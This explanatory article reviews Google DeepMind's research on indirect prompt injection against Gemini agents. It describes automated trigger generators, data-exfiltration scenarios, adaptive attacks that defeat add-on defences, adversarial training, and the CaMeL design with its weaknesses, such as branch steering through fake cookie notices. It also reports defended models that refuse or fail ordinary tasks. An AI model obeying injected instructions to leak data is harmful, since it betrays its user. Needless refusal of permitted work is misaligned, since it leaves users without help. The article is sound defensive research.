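# Google DeepMind's research on defending Gemini against prompt injection

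## What prompt injection is and how DeepMind tests Gemini against it

In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in an email, a document or a web page so that an AI model that retrieves it obeys the attacker instead of the user. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that can act for a user by calling tools. A tool call is a request by the model to run an outside function, such as sending an email or changing a calendar entry. An agent that follows the attacker's instructions can leak private data or misuse the permissions its user gave it.

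The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In a January 2025 post, *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Google credits Kai Greshake and a team at NVIDIA with naming the indirect form. OWASP, a software security foundation, now ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models.

In 2025, Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, published two responses to prompt injection, an attack that exploits a weakness in how language models read text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) describes how DeepMind attacks Gemini in automated tests and trains it to resist. The other response, a system called CaMeL, limits the damage that a successful attack can do.

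### Why an agent follows the wrong instructions

Suppose a user mentions their passport number to an agent and later in the conversation asks it to summarise their latest emails. One of those emails is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the passport number to an outside address. When the agent retrieves the email to write the summary, the instruction enters the model's context window (the text it processes at one time), which also contains the user's request and the passport number. If the model follows the instruction, it issues a send-email call that sends the number to that address, without the attacker having to break into an account.

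SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, but it has a known fix. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for something harmless, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which tell the database engine in advance which part of a request is the command and which part is only a value, so the engine cannot run anything typed into the value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers cannot build the same separation into a language model. A model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and it does this the same way for a command as for a quotation. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

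Developers mark the parts of a modern model's input with role tags, which label one passage as the user's message and another as a tool's output, and train the model to give the user's message more authority. But the model has only learned to follow these labels, and nothing outside it enforces them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

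In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how weakly role labels affect the way a model represents text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on those activations. They then gave it text whose style didn't match its tag, such as passages that sounded like a user but carried a tool tag. In three of the models, style outweighed the tag, and the classifier gave those passages a probability between 78.7 and 87.6 percent of being user text.

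The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that 2 percent succeeded where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. Their method needs access to a model's internals, and their detailed case study used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, so applying the finding to Gemini is an inference. The finding does fit DeepMind's description of the problem, that models sometimes fail to tell a user's instructions from commands embedded in retrieved data.

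### Jailbreaks, safety and security

Indirect injection differs from jailbreaking, in which users write prompts to get a model to break its own rules, because the user is the victim rather than the adversary. The user has asked for something ordinary and may never see the text that caused the harm. Direct prompt injection falls between the two. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) defines it as an attack in which the attacker enters malicious commands straight into the prompt.

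DeepMind's researchers also distinguish security from safety. Safety here concerns harmful output, such as hate speech, that a model's policies forbid no matter who asks for it. Security concerns an adversary who turns the system against its user, for example by extracting private data without permission. The two need different tests. A filter for hateful or dangerous language would find little to catch in a polite request to email someone a passport number. Sending that email is a breach only if someone other than the user asked for it, and the model has trouble tracking who made a request.

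### The attacker and the objective

A security test begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do and know. In DeepMind's threat model, the attacker controls a piece of data that the agent will retrieve, such as the body of an email, but not the user's request. The attacker has not seen the conversation or the private data in it. A trigger is the text that the attacker plants to set off the unwanted action.

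The attack is harder because the attacker doesn't know what is in the user's conversation. The trigger cannot name the passport number the attacker wants or refer to what the user was just discussing. It has to make the model find the sensitive item in whatever conversation is present and send it out. A trigger that works this way is also more dangerous than one tailored to a single victim, because the attacker can send the same email to any number of people.

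The attacker's aim can be written as an optimisation problem:

$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\Big[\Pr\big(M(c, u, r_t) = a(s_c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is a conversation drawn from a population $D$ of possible conversations, and $s_c$ is the private item it contains. The user's request is $u$, the retrieved email containing trigger $t$ is $r_t$, and $M$ is the model. The tool call $a(s_c)$ delivers the private item to the attacker. The attacker wants the single trigger most likely to make the model send out the private item, averaged over conversations the attacker has never seen.

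DeepMind estimates this average with a trigger's attack success rate, the share of unseen test conversations in which the trigger works, and reports the rate of the best trigger found. A trigger works only if the model produces a correctly formed tool call containing the private data. An agent that abandons the summary, or sends the attacker an email without the passport number, counts as having withstood the attack. The success rate therefore measures only completed data theft and leaves out other ways an injection might disrupt the agent's work.

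### Test conversations and attack generators

To avoid using real users' private conversations, Shi and colleagues had Gemini write synthetic ones. Each is an exchange between a user and an assistant that includes a private detail. In the email version, it ends with the user asking for a summary of the last email, followed by the retrieved email. The researchers prepared 2,000 conversations for each scenario. The scenarios cover email and calendar tools and three kinds of secret: passport numbers, US social security numbers, and reset tokens, the codes that let someone set a new password on an account. The researchers divided the conversations into training, validation and test sets so that they could score each trigger on examples that weren't used to develop it.

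Writing triggers by hand means submitting one, reading the response, revising and trying again. Google DeepMind, in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), called this slow and inefficient, particularly when the models themselves keep changing. The team automated the work with four attack generators:

- Actor-Critic uses one language model to propose triggers and revises them according to how probable the target model says a successful attack would be.
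- Beam Search starts from a plain request and appends random tokens, keeping those that raise the probability of success.
- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which the researchers adapted from a method for breaking safety rules, explores many natural-language variants at once and drops the weak ones.
- Linear Generation also has a language model write the triggers, but works through them in a single sequence instead of a branching search.

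The generators differ in how much access they assume the attacker has. Actor-Critic and Beam Search need probability scores from the target model, which an outsider attacking a finished product would not normally see. TAP needs only the text the model returns. Google defends assuming the greater access by arguing that a weak attack reveals little about how vulnerable a system is, since it may fail only because its trigger is poor.

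### How Gemini 2.0 fared without defences

Shi and colleagues ran three attacks against Gemini 2.0 with no added defences and scored the resulting triggers on 500 test conversations. In each setting, the most successful attack worked in at least 72.2 percent of conversations, and in one setting it worked in all of them. Producing a highly successful trigger cost less than $10.

In two settings, TAP obtained reset tokens in 99.6 to 100 percent of cases, according to the full results in the paper's appendix. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes all the attacks as struggling to extract them. Reset tokens were harder for the other methods to obtain, but they were not reliably protected.

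A second set of measurements shows how much the choice of attack matters. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the next generation of models, includes results for the email scenario with passport numbers, again on 500 unseen conversations. Its figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash differ slightly from those of Shi and colleagues. Flash is a faster, lighter line of Gemini models, and Flash-Lite is smaller still. The numbers for Gemini 1.5 Flash below are calculated from the changes between generations that the Gemini team reported.

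| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 96.2% | 68.0% | 52.0% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 67.2% | 75.4% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 98.4% | 64.8% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly less secure than its predecessor when each model is judged by the most successful attack against it, the highest figure in each column. This is the relevant comparison because a real attacker can choose whichever method works best. TAP's success rate rose by 16.2 percentage points to nearly 100% on the newer model, although tests using only Actor-Critic and Beam Search would have suggested that it was considerably more secure.

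The Gemini team's explanation is that a more capable model is also better at following the elaborate natural-language scenarios, such as role-play, that TAP produces. It likewise attributes the lower success rates of Actor-Critic and TAP against Flash-Lite to the model being weaker, not more resilient. This is plausible, but the comparison does not separate capability from other differences between the models, and Flash-Lite did worse than Flash against Beam Search. If the explanation is right, making models more capable will not by itself make them secure, and developers have to work on security directly, for instance through adversarial training, which further trains a model on successful attacks paired with the correct behaviour.

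### What the test leaves out

Shi and colleagues tested Gemini without the safeguards that surround it in Google's products, so a 98 percent success rate does not mean that 98 percent of malicious emails would have worked against Gmail users. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes tests closer to the finished product, in which Google simulates end-to-end attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with a given defence switched on and then off. The post gives no success rates, so outsiders cannot compare those results with the 2025 figures.

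In other respects the test is easier than real use. The attacker needs only one tool call beyond what the user asked for, while a real agent may take many steps, each of which can bring in more untrusted material or do more damage. The attacks were also mostly text, although Gemini accepts images, audio and video, where an attacker could also try to place instructions.

A success rate also doesn't measure how often anyone attempts such attacks. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched for injections in Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages. The researchers looked for known injection phrases, had Gemini sort the matches, and checked the remainder by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, or text meant to make assistants recommend a business. Few injections aimed at stealing data, and those were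 crude, though the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media and doesn't cover private inboxes, which the attacker in DeepMind's test targets.

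## The case for training the model to resist

Developers can try to stop prompt injection by adding protections around a model, such as a warning in the prompt or a second model that looks for attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* argues that these protections are not enough. New attacks can get past external filters, and the filters don't fix the root cause, which is that the model confuses instructions with data. Google DeepMind therefore uses adversarial training, which it also calls "model hardening", to teach Gemini itself to recognise and ignore injected instructions.

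The researchers describe training as necessary but not sufficient, and they cite a consensus among academics that training alone cannot fully remove this kind of vulnerability. They aim to make attacks harder and more expensive.

### Eight add-on defences

Shi and colleagues first tested eight defences that leave the model unchanged. They used Gemini 2.0 in a scenario where an attacker tries to obtain a passport number through a trigger in a shared calendar event. With no defence, the best trigger from each attack generator worked in 96.8 to 100 percent of test conversations.

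Four of the defences change the text that the model reads:

- In-context learning adds a description of prompt injection, with examples, before the retrieved material.
- Spotlighting inserts control tokens throughout the retrieved text and tells the model not to trust instructions that appear between them.
- Paraphrasing has another model reword the retrieved text, in case the trigger depends on its exact wording.
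- The Warning defence adds a message after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal the user's private information.

The other four try to detect an attack:

- A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable, such as a string of random tokens.
- Self-reflection asks the same model whether the retrieved text and its own response amount to an injection.
- The retrieved data classifier asks a separate model whether the response seems to follow instructions in the retrieved text.
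- The user instruction classifier asks a separate model whether the response makes sense given the user's request alone. It never sees the retrieved text.

The researchers tested each defence in two ways. In the static test, they developed triggers against undefended Gemini 2.0, then tried them with the defence on. In the adaptive test, they developed the triggers with the defence already running, as an attacker who knew about it would. The table shows attack success rates for some of the most informative cases.

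| Defence | Attack | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | TAP | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Actor-Critic | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Self-reflection | Beam Search | 21.2% | 66.2% |
| Warning | TAP | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| User instruction classifier | TAP | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Actor-Critic | 68.2% | 5.0% |

In the static test, spotlighting stopped more than four in five Actor-Critic attacks, but it stopped fewer than one in five with adaptive triggers. The adaptive version of the attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 pairings of a defence with an attack.

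In the other eight pairings the adaptive attack did worse, which is odd, because knowing about a defence should not hurt the attacker. The researchers suspect the problem was in the search for triggers. A defence can make the score that guides the search noisy without making the model safer. The search then stalls, but triggers developed against the undefended model still work. Earlier research on neural networks found a similar effect, known as gradient obfuscation.

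The retrieved data classifier's 5.0 percent attack success rate is therefore misleading, since ready-made triggers beat the classifier 68.2 percent of the time. A real attacker could try both kinds of attack, so a fairer measure of each defence is the highest success rate in either test. By that measure, six of the eight defences failed at least 66 percent of the time. Only the Warning defence, at 10.8 percent, and the user instruction classifier, at 3.0 percent, did well.

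### Why the two best defences may be overfitted

Both defences suit the test unusually well. The user always asks for a summary, and the attacker always needs one extra tool call that sends out private data. The user instruction classifier only has to detect that summarising an event does not require changing it. If the user had asked the agent to forward work emails to a work account, an injection could change the destination address, and the forwarding call would still look plausible. The classifier might also block legitimate actions that look unrelated to the request, and the researchers did not measure how often this happens.

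The Warning defence has a similar weakness. It tells the model not to share private information, but users sometimes want an agent to share it, for instance when booking travel. Shi and colleagues say the Warning and classifier defences probably overfit to this simple setting and may struggle with multi-step attacks.

The other defences also have drawbacks. In earlier static tests on Gemini 1.5, the retrieved data classifier wrongly flagged 82.1 percent of harmless examples with Flash and 31.1 percent with Pro. The researchers attribute this to the classifier being built to find unsafe content but tested on spam. They also found that results on Gemini 1.5 often contradicted those on Gemini 2.0, so developers cannot assume that a defence tuned for one generation will protect the next.

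### How DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5

The researchers first generated a large set of conversations that varied in the tools used, the topics discussed and the secrets an attacker might want. They intended this variety to teach the model a general defence rather than a response to one situation.

The researchers then created attacks on these conversations. TAP, Beam Search and Actor-Critic each yield only a few strong triggers, so they gave those triggers as examples to Linear Generation, which produced many thousands of variations.

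For each successful attack, the model also needed an example of the right behaviour. The researchers generated new responses with the Warning defence switched on and kept those in which the attack failed. They then used the user instruction classifier to remove any that still followed the attacker, leaving only responses that carried out the user's original request. The two most effective add-ons therefore helped produce the training data, and the training teaches the model to do, without the warning, some of what the Warning defence prompts it to do.

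The team used these examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given response. It also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, so it does not need a written answer for each attack. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether the resistance carries over to a tool the model was not trained to defend. The conversations and secrets in the test were also new.

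### What the training achieved

Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with adaptive triggers and compared the results with those for Gemini 2.0. In both scenarios the attacker wanted a passport number, and neither model had any external defence.

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
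| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The paper describes this as an average reduction of about 47 percent. The table shows that the figure is in percentage points:

$$\frac{99.8+66.2+74.8+100+96.8+98.6}{6}\approx 89.4$$

$$\frac{53.6+40.8+4.2+94.6+59.6+0}{6}\approx 42.1$$

The average success rate fell by about 47 points, from 89.4 to 42.1 percent, which is a relative fall of about 53 percent.

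Much of this improvement is against the Beam Search attack, whose average success rate fell from 86.7 to 2.1 percent. The average for the two natural-language attacks, TAP and Actor-Critic, fell only from about 91 to 62 percent. In the calendar scenario, the most successful attack still worked 94.6 percent of the time.

The calendar results show that resistance can carry over to a new tool, but not against every attack. Actor-Critic's success rate fell further in the calendar scenario than in the email one, while TAP's barely changed. The researchers suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly offset the training, which is similar to the Gemini team's explanation for TAP's success against Gemini 2.0.

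That explanation is hard to check because the paper does not report results for a version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training. The two generations differ in many other ways, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from the adversarial training. The researchers also used the same attack generators for training and testing. They acknowledge that the training may give some protection against other kinds of attack, but that the amount is unknown.

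Finding a trigger also did not seem to take more effort against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best trigger in each scenario against Gemini 2.5, compared with 2,700 for email and 4,320 for the calendar against Gemini 2.0. The new email trigger was much less effective than the old one, but the calendar trigger was nearly as effective as before and took half as many queries to find.

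Before the adaptive attacks, the researchers ran a static test of 1,799 prompts containing triggers developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were not in the training data. These attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent against Gemini 2.5. The researchers say that if they had stopped there, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

DeepMind also tried adding the Warning defence to the trained model. In the calendar scenario, this reduced TAP's success rate to 6.2 percent, compared with 94.6 percent for training alone and 10.8 percent for the Warning defence on Gemini 2.0. The combination worked better than either defence alone, which supports DeepMind's case for layered defences, but most of the protection in this test came from the Warning. The user instruction classifier reduced the success rate further, to 3.0 percent, on the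 untrained model. The argument for training therefore depends less on these scores than on the hope that a trained model will cope with situations that don't suit a simple add-on.

### Did the training make Gemini less useful?

Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training need not make a model worse at ordinary tasks, though earlier research often found that it did. Their main evidence is that the trained model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 1392 on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by people's preferences between their answers. That score matched those of other top models at the time. They add that Google included their data in Gemini's training because it did no such harm.

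The score shows that a model can have this training and still be competitive, but the training may have reduced performance in ways that other improvements in Gemini 2.5 could have hidden. A chatbot leaderboard also does not measure how well an agent completes tasks with tools, where over-cautious behaviour would do the most damage. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training.

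Researchers have run such tests on open models, and the results depend heavily on the training method. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested SecAlign, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer the answer to the user's request over the answer to an injected one, on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted injections. With no attack present, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8 percent of the tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2 percent after it.

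One cause was that SecAlign's training data always placed the injection at the end of the input, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction can be the user's own request. A model trained this way returned an empty response when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. The researchers instead put about half of the injections at the beginning and used the original model's answers as training examples. With these changes, the model lost at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight benchmarks.

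*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports the same contrast in smaller models. Models trained with SecAlign or another early method, StruQ, failed at the first step of 47 to 77 percent of harmless tasks, before reading any outside material. The undefended models failed about 3 percent of the time. A model trained with the revised Meta-SecAlign method completed 85.6 percent of tasks, compared with 86.6 percent for a closely related undefended model.

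Other work points to similar causes. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that fine-tuned defences can reject harmless text because of its position, certain words or an unfamiliar topic. *RAISED* (2026) found that standard training methods shifted a model's answers to ordinary questions, while training on the model's own outputs kept them close to the original. Another drawback it identifies is that an agent may leave a task unfinished when it legitimately needs guidance from a tool's output.

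DeepMind's method avoids some of these problems. It uses varied conversations, and it keeps the corrected responses as close as possible to what the model would normally produce. A more recent method makes that idea explicit. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, train a model to respond to an injected input as the original model would respond if the injection were removed:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}})=\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

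Here $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the probability a model gives to each possible response to input $x$. With this target, security and usefulness do not conflict, because the right response to an attack is the ordinary response to the user. When the researchers combined this with adversarial training on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, its average score on six general benchmarks rose from 88.9 to 89.1 percent, and its AgentDojo score without attacks rose from 89.7 to 90.7 percent. An adaptive attack with up to 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8 percent of AgentDojo tasks, down from 81.3 percent, even though the training had not used that attack method.

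Given these results, DeepMind's claim that adversarial training does not have to make a model less useful is credible, but the results do not establish that the training had no downsides for Gemini.

### Are more capable models safer?

DeepMind's researchers have attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The models' general ability improved greatly, but their resistance to injection did not improve as much, and models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

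The technical report *Gemini 2.5* describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as less resilient than the smaller Flash model and takes this as a sign that greater capability still limits the defences. In the email scenario, Actor-Critic succeeded 61.4 percent of the time against Pro and 40.8 percent against Flash, and Beam Search succeeded 63.8 percent of the time against Pro and 4.2 percent against Flash. But TAP succeeded less often against Pro (30.8 percent) than against Flash (53.6 percent), although the Gemini team's explanation of TAP implies that it should work better against a more capable model.

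Studies of other companies' models also had mixed results. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that models producing higher-quality work were more likely to carry out harmful actions under attack. *INFUSE* (2026) found no consistent pattern. Attacks succeeded 26.3 percent of the time against GPT-5, 12.6 percent against the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4 percent against the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

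The broadest comparison comes from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's attack success rate with its score on a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be harder to attack, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Within Anthropic's Claude family, the more capable models were more resistant. Yet attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent of the time against Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, although both models scored around 85 percent on the science test.

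The evidence supports DeepMind's claim that capability does not guarantee security, but it does not show that more capable models are generally easier to attack. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and how its developer trained it matter more than its capability. Training does not guarantee security either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of the 13 models despite DeepMind's adversarial training.

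## The case for building protection around the model

Adversarial training makes a trigger less likely to work, but the outcome still depends on how the model reacts to it. Some security researchers think the model is the wrong place to put the protection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that blocking 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the 1 percent that get through.

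If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-0.99^{\,n}$$

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 300. Real attackers can do better, because they can revise a trigger after each failure.

The alternative is a system-level defence, which uses ordinary software around the model and does not rely on the model recognising an attack. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They note that computer vision researchers have worked for over a decade on adversarial examples, inputs that fool a model, without solving the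 problem. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It makes the worst-case assumption that the attacker chooses which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model follows it. Under that assumption, spotlighting gives no protection, because for any reversible way of marking untrusted text, there is a possible model that follows the marked version as readily as the plain one. Spotlighting can still help with a real model, but only to the extent that the model treats marked text as data rather than instructions.

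Dongol also proves that a very simple system-level defence works. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, software permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. An injected tool call then cannot leak anything that the agent's normal work would not have disclosed. But the agent can no longer use those tools for its user either, so it could not read a file and then email someone about it.

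### The Dual LLM pattern and its flaw

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an agent's work between two models so that the agent can keep its tools. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, stores the quarantined model's answers and gives the privileged model only their labels, such as `$VAR1`.

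The CaMeL paper, by a team from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tests this idea on an example that Willison reproduces. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. Suppose an attacker has edited those notes.

With no defence, the agent reads the notes in the same context as the request. An instruction planted in the notes could make it call any of its tools, for example to delete files or send the user's whole inbox to a stranger.

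In the Dual LLM pattern, the privileged model has the controller fetch the notes, uses the quarantined model to extract the address and the document name, and then has the controller fetch and send the document. An instruction in the notes to delete files has no effect, because only the quarantined model reads the notes and it cannot call tools.

The attacker can still tell the quarantined model to return a different address. The agent then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker. In CaMeL's terms, the pattern protects the control flow (the choice and order of actions) but not the data flow (the values passed into those actions).

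In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined the 144 combinations of a user task and an attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so separating the two models is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan could already contain the actions the attacker needs.

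### How CaMeL protects the data

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", keeps the two models and adds a way to track each value and check where it goes. The privileged model, or planner, writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified plan for the request about Bob would look like this:

```python
notes = get_meeting_notes()
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, str)
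address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailStr)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the tools' outputs, so it needs information in advance about what form those outputs will take. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add this information to the tool descriptions in their tests for *Can CaMeLs Talk?* before the agents could work reasonably well.

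An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It calls the tools and passes the notes to the quarantined model, which must return each answer in the format the program specifies. Here `EmailStr` requires the second answer to be an email address. This stops the model from returning a paragraph of instructions, but the model could still return an attacker's address.

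For that reason, the interpreter attaches capabilities to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. "Sources" record where a value came from, and "Readers" record who may see it. Values derived from other values carry this history. Because `address` comes from the notes, which are untrusted, it is untrusted too.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their capabilities. The function either allows or denies the call and returns a reason. One policy in CaMeL's tests allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source, such as the user. If a policy denies a call, the system can ask the user to approve it.

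Suppose that the policy for sending email allows a call only if the user has marked the recipient as a known contact and that person may read the attachment. Otherwise, CaMeL asks the user. If Bob is a known contact, the planted instructions would have these effects:

| Planted instruction | No defence | Dual LLM | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's files | The agent may delete them | No effect | No effect |
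| Give the attacker's address as Bob's | The attacker may get the document | The attacker may get the document | CaMeL asks the user before sending |
| Name a document Bob may not read | Bob may get it | Bob may get it | CaMeL asks the user before sending |
| Name the wrong document, which Bob may read | Bob may get the wrong document | Bob may get the wrong document | Bob may get the wrong document |

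If Bob were not yet a known contact, CaMeL would also ask the user about his real address, because that comes from the notes too. Capabilities record where a value came from but not whether it is correct, so the user would have to notice a wrong address.

CaMeL-style capabilities can also block harmless actions. Dongol models an agent that gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an outsider's email, asks it to write a reply, and sends the result. Without capabilities, an injection can make the model quote the notes in the reply. With them, the reply counts as private because one of its inputs was private, so the system blocks it even when it contains nothing from the notes.

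### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the guarantee for control flow precisely. In simplified notation, if $u$ is the user's request, $e$ is the trusted description of the tools and $d$ is any untrusted data, then

$$P=\text{Plan}(u,e), \qquad \text{Calls}(P,d)\in\text{Paths}(P)\ \text{ for every } d$$

The plan $P$ does not depend on the untrusted data $d$, so the agent's tool calls always follow one of the paths already in the plan. The data can influence which path the agent takes but cannot add a new one. CaMeL also guarantees that each call satisfies the security policies, so its protection for data is only as good as those policies.

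The guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy. If the user pastes an attacker's text into the request, the planner will read it. The guarantee also covers only a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when several CaMeL agents pass messages to one another.

The freedom to choose between paths matters most when a plan has many of them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Ilia Shumailov and Florian Tramèr worked on both the original system and this adaptation. The planner has no access to the screen, so its plans have to cover everything that might appear there. They averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for AgentDojo tasks.

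An attacker can exploit this by putting a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan already includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and goes to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov, 2026) reports that such attacks, tested on 101 tasks, succeeded 89.5 percent of the time against agents using a plain Dual LLM design and 94.4 percent against standard agents.

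Policies could in principle stop some of these attacks, but Foerster and colleagues did not test them. They argue that policies are hard to write for this kind of agent because a click at a point on the screen might log the user in or delete a file, whereas a call to send an email has a clear meaning. Zingrillo and colleagues instead propose deciding in advance which values and destinations each branch of a plan may use.

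A plan can even give an attacker almost complete control. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies, one task asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. Two attacks succeeded this way without adding anything to the plan.

Branches can also leak private information. Dongol describes a plan that sends an outsider either a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so the policy allows either message, but an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL's designers intended its STRICT mode to prevent this by also tracking the conditions under which a program acts. Dongol has not yet analysed that mode.

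CaMeL also cannot stop an attacker from falsifying content that no policy restricts. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email the day's schedule to their boss. The user supplies the boss's address, so an injection in the calendar cannot change it, but the injection can change what the email says.

The same problem arises when a user asks an agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file. If an attacker has replaced the file, the agent may pay the attacker while doing exactly what the user asked. The CaMeL paper treats this attack as outside what the system is meant to stop. Garby and colleagues suggest that any defence that tracks where information comes from has this limit, because detecting the fraud requires judging what the file says.

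### Policies and approvals

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that prompt injection is not fully solved. In a passage Willison quotes, it says that users must specify and maintain security policies, and that requests for approval can lead to fatigue. Willison shares both concerns, and admits that he still finds the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service confusing after two decades of work on application security.

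Policies are particularly hard to write for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that an agent can combine tools in new ways and visit any web address, so there is no fixed list of actions to write rules for. The requirements are often in ordinary language and may change as the task develops. They may also differ between users, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that CaMeL's policies are part of the system's design and that nobody has yet extended CaMeL to support permissions for individual users.

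One response is to have a language model write the policies. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use one model to translate written instructions into formal rules and a critic to check the result. On a set of medical tasks, the rules covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that most such translations rely on a model's output without validating it. The interpreter would then enforce any mistranslated rule.

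When no policy decides whether to allow an action, the fallback is to ask the user, but this brings back human error. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Dongol shows that the wording of the question matters too. If a user approves the next email without approving its exact contents, an injection can use that approval first to send private data. If the approval covers only the exact message, nothing else can be sent, although an attacker who can measure timing may still learn a little.

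Developers can reduce the number of approval requests users receive, but each method has a drawback. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that running its Claude Code agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, reduced these requests by 84 percent. This works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. The other common method, letting users permanently approve a type of action, gives an attacker more actions to exploit.

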